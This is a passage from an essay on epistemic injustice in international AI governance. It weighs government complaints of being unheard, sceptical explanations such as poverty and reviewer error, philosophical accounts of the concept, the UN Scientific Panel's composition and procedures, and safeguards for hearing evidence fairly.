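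Michael Caster of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 argues that states already use sovereignty in this way. Writing for CEIAS, he says China's calls to respect "cyber sovereignty" in practice mean deferring to state control of information. Adopting foreign technology in the name of sovereignty can also bring in another government's restrictions. Basu warns that a Chinese company's language model might censor material on the right to protest wherever people use it.

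One way to keep the remedy without shielding governments from criticism is to treat epistemic sovereignty as a right to add to an assessment, but not to remove what others have added. The minister could then submit an account of social harmony without preventing the journalists from submitting their list of arrests. Supporters of sovereignty may object that foreign assessors would still have the last word. The objection is serious when a state or a people is resisting outsiders, but it does not give a government the right to silence its own citizens.

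### Three questions to ask

To tell whether a government is misusing the charge, assessors can start by asking whether it gives its own critics the hearing it demands for itself. The minister's government does not, since it jails people for reporting the failures of its system. China also does badly, because it censors what its citizens can read and say online. The United States does better at home, where a bereaved mother could tell Congress what a chatbot had done to her son. But it voted against a body that collects evidence from other countries, so assessors should also ask whether a leading state listens to its foreign critics.

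A bad answer shows that the government is a poor representative of the people it silences and that assessors should not rely on its reports about its own systems, but its complaint may still be true.

Assessors should also ask whether others can check the claim. "The world ignores us" is too vague to check. The UN Scientific Panel's count of the countries missing from the main discussions of AI governance is far more precise, as is a statement that a ministry sent a warning on a certain date and never received a reply. If the government refuses to release the warning, assessors have a reason for doubt unrelated to the country's reputation.

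Finally, the claim has strong support if the affected communities make it independently. Assessors need to find out who pays a group and whether its members can disagree with officials because, as Basu notes, some of the Chinese organisations active in this field are "government-organized", though nominally non-governmental. If no community makes the claim, that proves little where speaking is dangerous, since the minority may be silent only because its journalists are in prison.

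China's complaint that developing countries have too little voice does badly on the first question and well on the second, and the evidence on the third is mixed. Costa Rica, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Brazil made similar complaints in Geneva, as did the delegates of Iraq and Uruguay at the General Assembly, speaking on behalf of the Group of 77 and China. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the UN Scientific Panel has warned that governments are working with evidence and perspectives that "do not necessarily reflect local realities". All these speakers are officials or experts, so Táíwò's worry about who is missing from the room remains. The complaint is probably true, even though China is a questionable advocate for it.

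### Self-serving speakers who are right

When a government stands to gain from a charge of epistemic injustice, assessors have reason to give its testimony less weight, but its interest is not evidence that the charge is false. If assessors conclude that a minister would have made the charge in a speech whether or not it was true, the speech should not change their opinion. Assessors who think the charge less likely to be true because they despise the government also harm others who make it honestly.

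A speaker with an obvious motive may still make a claim that anyone can verify. When Ukraine abstained in the vote on the Panel, its delegate objected that the expert Russia had nominated helped manage a leading state-owned bank and so might have a conflict of interest. Ukraine had strong reasons to oppose a Russian nominee, but other states could check where the expert worked without trusting Ukraine, and then judge whether the job mattered.

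The accusation of misuse can itself silence people. Zambia and China co-chair a UN group of countries that promotes training and resources for AI. Suppose a Zambian clinic reports that assessors have ignored its evidence about a diagnostic system, and an American official dismisses the report as merely repeating Beijing's position. The clinic then suffers a credibility deficit because of its government's diplomatic partners. If the official still holds that view after seeing the clinic's records, the deficit comes from prejudice.

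The committee that hears the foreign minister can take both the minister and the journalists seriously. It can agree that its categories are too narrow, add wrongful arrest to them, and ask to interview the journalists in prison.

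## Does the idea of epistemic injustice explain more than exclusion, poverty or error do?

A sincere charge of epistemic injustice may still misidentify the problem. A health ministry whose warnings about an AI system have no effect may suspect prejudice when the real cause is a poorly equipped laboratory, a rule that kept its delegate out of the meeting, or an assessor who misread its report. A sceptic can argue that causes like these explain all such cases, and that the concept of epistemic injustice adds only an accusation.

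### The sceptical case

Poverty and exclusion already explain much of what goes wrong. Indonesia's dispute over virus samples was mostly about money and conflicting interests, and the shortage of safety tests in Hausa is mainly a gap in evidence.

Ordinary error can also be large. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 ratings of published biomedical papers by 12,649 experts. In their most detailed model, differences between experts, such as how severe they were and which qualities they valued, accounted for 61% of the variation in ratings. Differences between papers and between journals accounted for only 7%, and gender and global affiliation for less than 1%.

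If AI assessors vary this much, some ministries will have sound warnings rejected repeatedly by chance. Suppose assessors reject half of all sound warnings at random, and 160 non-leading states each send three. The assessors will reject all three warnings from about 20 states. Each of the 20 sees only its own results and may understandably suspect prejudice.

Experiments that vary the author's country also give the sceptic some support. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports one with 4,147 scientists, in which any average difference was probably smaller than 0.3 points on a 16-point scale.

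Misdiagnosing the problem can lead to the wrong remedy. If a ministry's report contains too little data, training assessors to notice their prejudices will not add any, and the money would do more good as a grant to the ministry's laboratory. Training could even do harm if assessors learned to give weak evidence extra credit. *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice* cites several philosophers who share part of this worry. They argue that too narrow a focus on prejudice and oppression leaves out how to fairly distribute knowledge and the means of acquiring it.

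### What should remain when capacity and seats are equal

Defenders of the concept can accept all these explanations and still say that the explanations leave something out. Patients lose the same protection whether a clerk misfiles a warning or an assessor dismisses it out of prejudice, but only the assessor treats people as unfit to provide knowledge, and a grant would not correct that.

Prejudice can also be the reason an institution lacks money. A funder who assumes that African engineers cannot run a testing laboratory may refuse to pay for one, and the ministry's reports will then be weak for what seems a purely financial reason.

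Ward and colleagues' figures don't rule out prejudice either. Suppose 5% of papers come from poor countries, and experts unfairly rate them lower by 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary). That penalty is substantial, but it affects so few papers that it would explain only about 0.8% of the variation in all ratings. The experts also chose which papers to rate, so the data omit any paper they ignored because of where it came from. Since they mostly chose good papers, the papers probably varied less in quality than warnings about AI would.

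The competing explanations lead to different predictions. If poverty is the cause, we should expect assessors to discount a ministry less as its laboratory improves. If exclusion is the cause, the ministry should gain influence once it has a seat. Random error should affect leading states as often as others. If prejudice is the cause, we should expect assessors to keep discounting the ministry even when its laboratory and seat are as good as any other ministry's.

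The experiment with identical reports from American and Ghanaian laboratories would test this. Researchers could also study real decisions, as Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) did in *Bias at the Borderline*. They used data from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that makes its reviews of rejected papers public, and examined 10,416 papers whose scores were too close to the threshold to settle the outcome. A senior reviewer, called an area chair, had to decide on each one. At equal scores, area chairs accepted papers with no author from a top-25 institution less often, by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

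That gap does not establish prejudice, because the chairs may have noticed strengths or weaknesses that the scores did not reflect. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore looked at what happened to the papers later, including how often other researchers cited them and where the rejected ones were published. If the chairs had held outsiders to a higher standard, outsiders' papers should have done better than other papers that received the same decision, whether accepted or rejected. The researchers found no reliable sign of this in 27 tests covering institution, country and gender.

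But the chairs did seem to respond to who the authors were. The gap was 3.4 points for papers already posted online under their authors' names and 0.2 points for the rest. The chairs may have used an institution's reputation as a guide to quality. Anonymous review exists to prevent this, but if reputation was an accurate guide on average, the later outcomes would not show that the chairs had used it.

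In a similar study of AI warnings, technical reviewers would first score each warning without knowing which country it came from. Suppose that among warnings with equal scores, assessors dismiss more from non-leading states than from leading ones. Years later, investigators check 100 dismissed warnings from each group and find that 20 from leading states were correct, compared with 35 from non-leading states. If the accepted warnings from non-leading states were also correct more often, the assessors probably held those states to a higher standard. Prejudice would be a likely reason if the states also had equal laboratories and seats, though a wish to please a powerful government could have the same effect. The investigators would have to be equally thorough everywhere, because if they rarely visited clinics in poor countries, they would confirm too few of those countries' warnings and could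 miss the prejudice.

Nobody appears to have done such a study, so the prediction remains untested for AI. On the evidence so far, the sceptic is right about most of what goes wrong in international assessment, including why some countries are absent and some languages go untested. The concept of testimonial injustice helps with the narrower question of why assessors might reject a warning despite good evidence for it.

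### Is Fricker's account too narrow?

Other critics think Fricker's account leaves out too much because it depends on prejudice. Doan (2018), in *Resisting Structural Epistemic Injustice*, draws on years of work with community groups in Detroit that opposed Michigan's Public Act 436. The law lets the governor suspend local democracy in a city in financial trouble by appointing an emergency manager to run it. Doan calls one effect epistemic redlining, after the practice of refusing mortgages to residents of particular neighbourhoods. The state treated a city's debts as a sign that its residents, most of them Black, lacked credibility. An official could apply such a law without personal prejudice.

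Doan builds on theories of recognition, which concern people's need for others to acknowledge them. Giladi (2018), in *Epistemic Injustice: A Role for Recognition?*, uses the philosopher Axel Honneth's version, in which people need recognition to develop self-confidence, self-respect and self-esteem. Misrecognition occurs when a society acknowledges a group but gives it less respect than the majority, and nonrecognition when it does not acknowledge the group at all. An assessment body misrecognises people in a poor country if it files all their reports under "anecdotes". Nonrecognition would mean never considering that people there might have something to report.

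Doan prefers the philosopher Nancy Fraser's version, in which the wrong lies in institutions rather than in damaged self-confidence. Doan extends it to knowledge, so that people suffer epistemic injustice whenever an institution's norms prevent them from taking part in inquiry as equals. Outsiders can check this without guessing what anyone is thinking. For example, if assessors accepted evidence only from institutes with access to a model's internal logs, they would shut out most ministries, even if no assessor was prejudiced.

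Doan also objects that Fricker relies on prejudiced hearers to notice and correct their fault, while the people they disbelieve can only wait. The political theorist Glen Coulthard, whom Doan cites, argues that without struggle the powerful keep setting the terms on which they grant recognition. Doan therefore wants more than fair treatment under existing standards. Fraser would call such treatment an affirmative remedy, and a change to the standards a transformative one. In AI assessment, judging every ministry's test results fairly would be an affirmative remedy, and letting nurses and patients help decide what counts as a test would be a transformative one.

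If every norm that keeps people from taking part as equals is an epistemic injustice, as this broad account holds, the term covers exclusion and much of poverty and cannot explain anything beyond them. Some of these norms are also worth having. A requirement to submit test data may exclude ministries without statisticians, but it also prevents false alarms. Doan's description of the bad norms as "dysfunctional" suggests how to tell them from the useful ones. A norm deserves suspicion if it makes assessors miss the truth, as Michigan officials did when they disregarded thousands of complaints about Flint's water.

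### When a whole framework is replaced

The Indian political theorist Rajeev Bhargava (2013), in *Overcoming the epistemic injustice of colonialism*, defines epistemic injustice as what happens when colonisers' concepts replace or damage those a people use to understand themselves and their world. Colonised peoples had concepts of their own that colonisers displaced, whereas the women who coined "sexual harassment" needed a term that did not yet exist.

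Collste (2019), in *Cultural Pluralism and Epistemic Injustice*, identifies three forms of epistemic injustice in Bhargava's work. People may lose access to their own concepts, keep them but see others treat them as inferior, or find that the colonisers have distorted them. Colonisers distorted them, for example, when they saw the people they ruled as a mass and decided that their traditions had no idea of the individual. A well-meaning AI assessor could make the same mistake by assuming that African objections to AI are always about community, and so overlook a woman in Nairobi who wants her own medical records kept private.

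Collste largely agrees with Bhargava but finds parts of the theory unclear:

- **Which parts of a culture?** Colonial rule left religious life in India fairly intact, according to Collste, while Christianity largely replaced indigenous religions in Africa.
- **Which groups?** Indian castes may each have had their own framework, and an African Catholic belongs to two at once.
- **Can people with different frameworks understand each other?** If not, nobody could criticise anyone else's. Bhargava avoids this conclusion by allowing that people can share two traditions.

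Cultures change all the time, and Collste asks whether it was a misfortune that Christianity replaced Roman religion. Collste argues that change becomes an injustice when a powerful group forces it on people, treats their culture as inferior, threatens their identity and security, and leaves them with a lasting sense of inferiority. A student from Pakistan told Collste that people there still considered everything Pakistani worth less than its Western counterpart.

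By that standard, African researchers do not suffer an injustice merely because they sort risks into the International AI Safety Report's categories, as Segun and colleagues did. Nobody forced them to, and they admire the report. But people can also admire a framework because they have learned to think less of their own. According to Bhargava, people cannot ignore Western ideas, which may have universal value, but they also cannot fully free those ideas from their history of empire.

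Collste recommends that scholars recover their own traditions, as Bhargava did by studying the edicts of Asoka, an Indian emperor of the third century BC. Assessors could then compare concepts from several traditions. That would require funding for historians and philosophers as well as computing power, so the sceptic's advice to fund research applies here too.

### Harms and wrongs

Dunne and Kotsonis (2024), in *Carving at the Joints*, distinguish harming people from wronging them, which critics on both sides often treat as the same thing. To harm people is to make them worse off, and to wrong them is to breach a duty owed to them. A restaurant that takes a rival's customers by serving better food harms the rival's owner but does not wrong him. A trespasser who damages nothing wrongs the landowner without harming her.

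Meluvor (2025) points out in *Against Epistemic Harm* that Fricker tends to conflate harming someone with wronging them. For Fricker, the main harm of testimonial injustice is that the hearer treats the speaker as an object. But Fricker also accepts that people may justifiably disbelieve Matilda, a habitual liar. On this account, they harm her without wronging her.

Meluvor goes further and argues that being disbelieved is not in itself a harm. It may leave people no worse off, for instance if they never find out or were hoping that nobody would believe them. They are still wronged, and the disbelief may still have harmful consequences, sometimes for somebody else. In a case Meluvor takes from the philosopher Jeremy Wanderer, a swimmer ignores a lifeguard's shark warning out of prejudice, and a shark kills him. The swimmer wrongs the lifeguard but suffers the harm himself. Similarly, assessors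 wrong a Kenyan nurse if they dismiss her evidence, but the patients who suffer as a result may be in Peru.

The distinction helps to sort the AI cases:

| Case | Harmful? | Wrongful? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors disregard a true warning because of a misprint they could not have noticed | Yes | No |
| Assessors accurately discount a true warning from a ministry that lacks access to the model | Yes, if the fault persists | Not by the assessors, but perhaps by whoever withheld access |
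| Assessors dismiss a warning out of prejudice, but the developer has already repaired the fault | No | Yes |
| Assessors dismiss a true warning out of prejudice, and patients suffer | Yes | Yes |
| Assessors lose a true warning through carelessness, and patients suffer | Yes | Yes, but not a testimonial injustice |
| A developer knowingly sells a model that is unsafe in Hausa | Yes | Yes, but it wrongs people as users, not as knowers |
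| Assessors willfully ignore a community's concept, and the damage it describes continues | Yes | Yes |

Patients need protection in all the harmful cases, so assessors should act on a fault without waiting to establish whether prejudice was involved. Wrongs without harm are easier to miss, because no injured patient prompts an investigation. But if assessors dismissed a warning out of prejudice when the fault had already been repaired, they may, for the same reason, dismiss a later warning about a fault that has not been repaired.

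## What would make an international AI assessment body fair to those who inform it?

Fricker's main remedy for testimonial injustice is a personal virtue, the habit of noticing prejudice in one's own judgements and correcting for it. Assessors who have dismissed a ministry's warning out of prejudice can try to develop this habit, but the rules they work under may still keep good evidence from reaching them.

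### Why good assessors are not enough

Elizabeth Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, agrees that individual virtue matters but argues that the systems through which people gather and judge testimony must be just too. According to Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson*, she separates transactional injustice, which occurs between individuals, from structural injustice, which occurs at the level of institutions. She identifies three sources of credibility deficits that call for structural remedies:

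- **Unequal access to the markers of credibility.** Hearers look for signs of reliability, such as a good education, that some groups have had less chance to acquire.
- **Ethnocentrism.** People tend to favour their own group, often without meaning any harm.
- **Shared reality bias.** People who talk to one another a lot come to see the world alike.

All three could lead assessors to discount a rural clinic's report even if no assessor were prejudiced. The assessors may look for a recognised benchmark and fluent English, which are reasonable signs of care but hard for the clinic to supply. They may know a developer's engineers from university and accept what they say in a phone call. If the assessors mostly talk to one another about loss of control, a report about missed heart attacks may seem off topic to them.

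Anderson thinks telling such people to correct themselves would do little good, because they do not see their habits as a problem. Where racial segregation turns harmless favouritism into a serious disadvantage, for instance, her remedy is to end the segregation. More generally, she recommends integration, or bringing different people and institutions into the same inquiry. Fricker has since credited Anderson with the structural form of testimonial injustice in a talk listed in the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*.

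Christman adds that structural remedies depend on individuals. Affirmative action in the United States has worked less well than it might have because many white Americans do not accept its purpose. Similarly, assessors who resent a rule requiring them to explain every rejection could comply by writing "insufficient evidence" each time.

In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, Fricker (2009) argues that an institution's procedures alone cannot be virtuous, because they have no will and nobody can praise or blame them. The people who carry them out can have a virtue together if they jointly commit to a good end and reliably achieve it. Fricker takes this idea of joint commitment from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, who holds that anyone who abandons such a commitment owes the others an explanation.

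An assessment body can be fair even if its members do not privately care much about fairness. Fricker imagines an appointments committee whose members find its equal-opportunity procedures laborious but go along with them in the right spirit. The committee still has the virtue of fairness if it reliably gives candidates equal opportunities.

An assessment body has to be fair for the right reason. Fricker imagines a debating society whose members are all prejudiced, but in opposite directions, so that the debate as a whole is neutral. She denies that this is a virtue, because the neutrality is accidental. A panel with members from every region could be fair in the same accidental way, and it might stop being fair as soon as one member left.

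Fricker thinks testimonial justice is basic to a free society because people cannot contest bad treatment unless someone hears them without prejudice. Her example is the police inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager whom white youths stabbed in London in 1993. His friend Duwayne Brooks, who was attacked with him, knew where the attackers had last been seen, but the officers did not follow up energetically on what he told them. An international body that judges evidence likewise needs a way for people to challenge its judgement.

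### Forty members and few rules

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave the UN Scientific Panel detailed rules for choosing its members but almost none for how they should work. Applications were open for five weeks in the autumn of 2025. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them. Guterres then proposed forty names to the Assembly. The criteria were expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists these in its FAQ but does not explain how reviewers weighed them. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the American delegate complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN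 had chosen the Panel.

The nationalities in the Panel's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI report of July 2026 give this distribution:

| UN regional group | Panel members | Share of Panel | Share of UN member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 20% | 28% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 25% | 28% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 12% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 17% |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 15 | 38% | 15% |

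The Western group's share of seats is two and a half times its share of states, though a panel chosen for expertise in AI could easily have been more lopsided. Nationality is also only a rough guide to what a member has seen. UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study* places the Egyptian member at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. She may know Egypt very well, but her seat does not guarantee that the panel will receive evidence from Egyptian clinics.

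Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Disclosure matters because four of the forty members work mainly at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found no individual declarations in the report or related documents. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend publishing the declarations and setting rules on when members must withdraw from a decision.

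They also criticise the Panel for naming its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. They stress that none of this is evidence that anyone has captured the Panel. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

The Assembly asked for one report a year, with shorter thematic briefs when the Panel thinks them necessary. It did not specify how members should select evidence, settle disagreements or approve a text, because governments could not agree on those principles. The members had to work out these rules while writing their first report. That took three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

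### How much say should governments have?

During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to guide the Panel on administration and governance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. The Global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence, according to Tony Oweke's account for the Council on Foreign Relations. Oweke had represented 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, so the account comes from one side of the dispute.

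The rule on nominations changed during negotiations. A June draft (UN, 2025) required "due consideration" of candidates nominated by member states or others. The 17 July draft (UN, 2025) dropped this requirement, and the final resolution restored it for member states only. A government can therefore nominate a scientist but cannot require that person's appointment. It also cannot guide the Panel's work.

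Two older bodies give governments much more influence than the International AI Safety Report does. One is the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and the other is IPBES, which assesses biodiversity and what people gain from nature. The AI report concentrates authority in its chair. Under the rules the UK government published for the first edition, the chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the report's scope and wording.

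| Body | Who settles the text | What governments do | Time per assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel | Its forty members | Nominate candidates and, through the General Assembly, appoint members | One year, with briefs in between |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | About one year |
| IPCC | Experts write the report, and governments approve its summary line by line | Set the rules, help define the questions and review drafts | Six to seven years |
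| IPBES | Experts write the report, and governments approve its summary | Set the rules, help define the questions and review drafts | Three years |

Developing countries had a reasonable case. Scientists who choose their own questions may choose ones that matter where they work, and a health ministry may know of failures that no researcher has published. Governments are also more likely to use an assessment they helped to shape. But a government that jails journalists for reporting wrongful arrests could use that influence to keep those arrests out of the assessment, and a state that leads in AI could use it to protect its developers.

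Line-by-line approval makes that danger worse, because it lets governments remove material. Tucker and colleagues call it the IPCC's sharpest independence problem, and Oweke reports that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a milder version, in which an advisory council could change a report's wording only if two-thirds of its members agreed to each amendment. That would stop one government from deleting a sentence about itself, but would not protect a small state whose evidence embarrassed two-thirds of the others.

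The International AI Safety Report has a better procedure. Advisers who still disagree with a nearly finished draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix, so governments' nominees can add to the record without removing what others have put there. But the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the advisory panel lists national seats only for the countries that Britain invited to its 2023 summit, so most non-leading states have no nominee who could request a footnote. The chair also settles the scope, so the choice of which harms count depends heavily on one person's virtue, as Anderson warns against.

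### When a seat changes nothing

Medina (2022) argues in *Group agential epistemic injustice* that a marginalised group can suffer injustice even when others include it in a discussion, because they may take up its contribution in a defective way that neutralises its power to resist. Medina describes two harms: the group loses influence over its own ideas, and the ideas lose their critical force. For examples, he draws on the philosopher Taylor Rogers's analysis of "#MeToo" and "intersectionality", terms that came from Black women and that others adopted in ways that disempowered them.

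In an AI assessment, a member from a country that doesn't lead in AI might submit a section on how foreign companies profit from her country's hospital records. Her colleagues might thank her, retitle the section "the digital divide" and conclude that her country needs more training courses. The report would carry her name but omit her criticism of the companies. The UN Scientific Panel's habit of treating dependence as a lack of capacity could have arisen this way, or all forty members could equally have held that view. Without a record of their discussions, nobody outside the Panel can tell.

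Evidence on whether inclusion changes findings is hard to interpret. The UN Scientific Panel, with its wider membership, covers human rights, culture and bias, while the 2026 International AI Safety Report dropped bias and privacy. But the General Assembly also gave the Panel a broader task, which could by itself explain the difference. Tucker and colleagues think that the Panel still gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, says little about the harms of existing systems, and mirrors the research interests of some of its best-known members. A defender could answer that the break-in at Hugging Face, only weeks later, vindicated those priorities. There is a clearer sign of an effect in government testing, where Kenya's institute added tasks on fraud and impersonation once it had more say, changing what testers looked for.

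The Panel could produce better evidence of its fairness by keeping its successive drafts. An outside researcher could then record who made each substantial proposal, how well the evidence supported it, and whether it changed a finding, a priority or only some wording. Suppose members from leading states made 60 well-supported proposals, of which 30 changed a finding, while members from elsewhere also made 60, of which only 10 did. A balanced list of members would not show this difference. The difference would not prove injustice, since some proposals may have concerned minor points, but the Panel would need to explain it.

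The Panel also makes disagreement hard to see. The General Assembly's mandate covers scientific assessment in general, and the Panel describes its task as documenting both consensus and disagreement. Yet its first report presents a "broad consensus" and adds only that no member need endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues want competing views set out with the evidence for each. Under their proposal, a member whose colleagues had edited the meaning out of her section could publish her original argument beside theirs.

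### Matching the safeguard to the wrong

No single rule would prevent every failure, because prejudice, carelessness, missing evidence and missing concepts need different remedies.

| Safeguard | What it mainly addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A logged reason for every rejected submission | Testimonial injustice and careless error | Warnings that people never send |
| A blinded first review | Prejudice about the source's country | Prejudice against a method |
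| Several working languages | Exclusion and mistranslation | Disbelief of a well-translated report |
| Field evidence from deployment | Gaps in evidence | Harms that fit no category |
| Affected people's help in choosing categories | Hermeneutical marginalisation | Low priority for a category once it exists |
| Published dissent | Inclusion without effect | People with no seat |
| Published interests and rules on withdrawal | Credibility excess for developers | Honest overconfidence in them |

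A useful log would state why assessors doubted a submission (the sender's expertise, access, track record or interest) and what further evidence would change their minds. The sender should receive this explanation and be able to appeal to someone who did not make the decision. The log would also reveal patterns. Suppose auditors pick 50 reports from leading states and 50 from others, all with equally good test data, and find that assessors rejected 10 of the first group and 25 of the second for "insufficient data". Each rejection might look defensible alone, but the assessors would need to explain the difference. Tucker and colleagues similarly ask the Panel to publish the evidence it receives and its responses to expert feedback. For submissions from journalists or clinics in danger, it should publish only totals.

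Blinding works best in two stages. A technical reviewer would first try to reproduce the failure from the prompts, the model's answers and its version, without being told the country. A second assessor would then learn the source and could adjust the verdict for its track record or interests, giving a reason for any change. At one computer science conference, area chairs favoured well-known institutions mainly when authors' names were already online, which suggests that hiding names makes a difference. However, a report about a chatbot's errors in Hausa reveals its region, and nobody can reproduce a patient's heart attack, so assessors have to rely on the log for those parts of the evidence.

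On its web page, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the summary of its preliminary report in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. A Bolivian official who reads only Spanish can see the Panel's conclusions but can't check the reasoning behind them. For people who submit evidence, being able to write in their own language matters more. An assessment body could accept submissions in any language, translate them by machine and keep the originals. It would then need to pay a human translator only when assessors were about to reject a report because of something in the translation, such as an apparent statement that a nurse injected a patient with insecticide.

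The largest gap in the Panel's design is that the resolution creates no channel for evidence from the field, such as a clinic's report of an AI failure. The Panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and although it may consult outside experts informally, a harm that nobody has published may never reach it. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI press release on the Hugging Face break-in, Panel member Qinghua Lu points out that aviation and medicine learned to manage risk partly through incident reporting. National institutes or universities could collect and publish reports of AI failures in the same way, and the Panel could then cite them without a change to its mandate.

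Local tests would also help. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* page, which summarises a brief the Panel issued in November, explains that test sets developed with native speakers let countries check how systems perform in their own languages. Having these tests would give a ministry one of the markers of credibility that Anderson describes, so assessors would have more reason to believe its next warning.

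Collecting more evidence will not help if the form has no place to record it. IPBES has procedures for bringing Indigenous and local knowledge into its assessments, including workshops where communities discuss drafts with the authors. An AI body could hold similar workshops with patients, herders and market traders before it decides on its incident categories. If it consulted them only afterwards, they would be in the same position as the Sarayaku, who could speak to the court but only under property law that others had written.

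### What the safeguards cost

Some of these measures would cost little. If a body received 600 submissions a year and spent half an hour explaining each decision, the log would take 300 hours, or about eight weeks of one person's time. Translation, workshops and field visits would cost far more. Paying for them could make the Panel more dependent on its donors, so Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling contributions so that no government's money is tied to a particular report. The General Assembly has also encouraged donors to pay for travel from developing countries, and wants all contributions made public.

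Delay is a more serious drawback. The Panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in about two months after the event, as an "advance unedited version". If it had followed the IPCC's timetable, the models involved would have been obsolete before governments read about them. But speed limits how much evidence authors can gather from people outside their usual circle, because it is easier to telephone a friend at a leading laboratory than to find a clinic in Lusaka. Oweke also notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the Panel's annual reports.

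The safeguards should therefore depend on the type of document. The Panel could publish an urgent brief quickly, mark its conclusions as provisional, and set a deadline for responding to new evidence and revising those conclusions. Blinding would serve no purpose when everyone knows which company's agents caused the incident. The annual report, next due in May 2027, allows time for translation, blinded review and published dissent.

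A clinic's records are usually weaker evidence than a controlled test, but a report can include them without losing rigour if it gives its level of confidence in each finding. Leaving them out would make its account of deployment less accurate, even if the report looked more rigorous. Findings based on developers' evidence also need a stated level of confidence. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel warns about companies assessing their own systems but then relies heavily on evidence from developers and those close to them.

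If the Panel published a record of who said what, members from repressive countries might avoid contradicting their governments. It could instead publish the arguments and the number of members who supported each, without names, and let members sign a dissent. Outsiders would then find it harder to trace whose proposals succeeded, unless the Panel gave a trusted researcher the full record in confidence.

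### Does fairness mean believing everyone equally?

Testimonial justice, as Fricker defines it for an institution, requires only that its members reliably neutralise prejudice when they judge credibility. Assessors can therefore follow these rules and still find some claims more credible than others. If one ministry sends prompts, answers and a record of accurate warnings, and another sends a press release, fair assessors will believe the first ministry more. They will also tell the second what is missing, and believe it more if it supplies it.

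Fairness also does not require assessors to investigate the most credible claims first. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that one reported fault is real and would harm 10,000 patients, and a 10% chance that another is real and would harm a million. The expected number of patients harmed is 6,000 for the first and 100,000 for the second. They should probably investigate the second claim first, although they doubt it more.

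Christman raises a harder problem about claims for which no accepted concept exists yet. Some people feel that a healthy limb does not belong to them and ask surgeons to remove it. They have complained that doctors do them an injustice by not properly hearing them. Whether doctors who refuse are insensitive depends on whether others come to see the desire as a genuine interest or an idiosyncratic preference, and Christman is unsure which it is. A rule that every unfamiliar complaint reveals an injustice would prejudge such cases, and so would a rule that only familiar complaints count.

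AI assessors will face the same uncertainty when a community reports that a chatbot is damaging how its elders settle disputes. They can record the complaint in the community's own words, mark it as unresolved, and ask both the elders and the young people who now avoid them what has changed. If the young people prefer the chatbot because the elders always ruled against them, the assessors should record that too.
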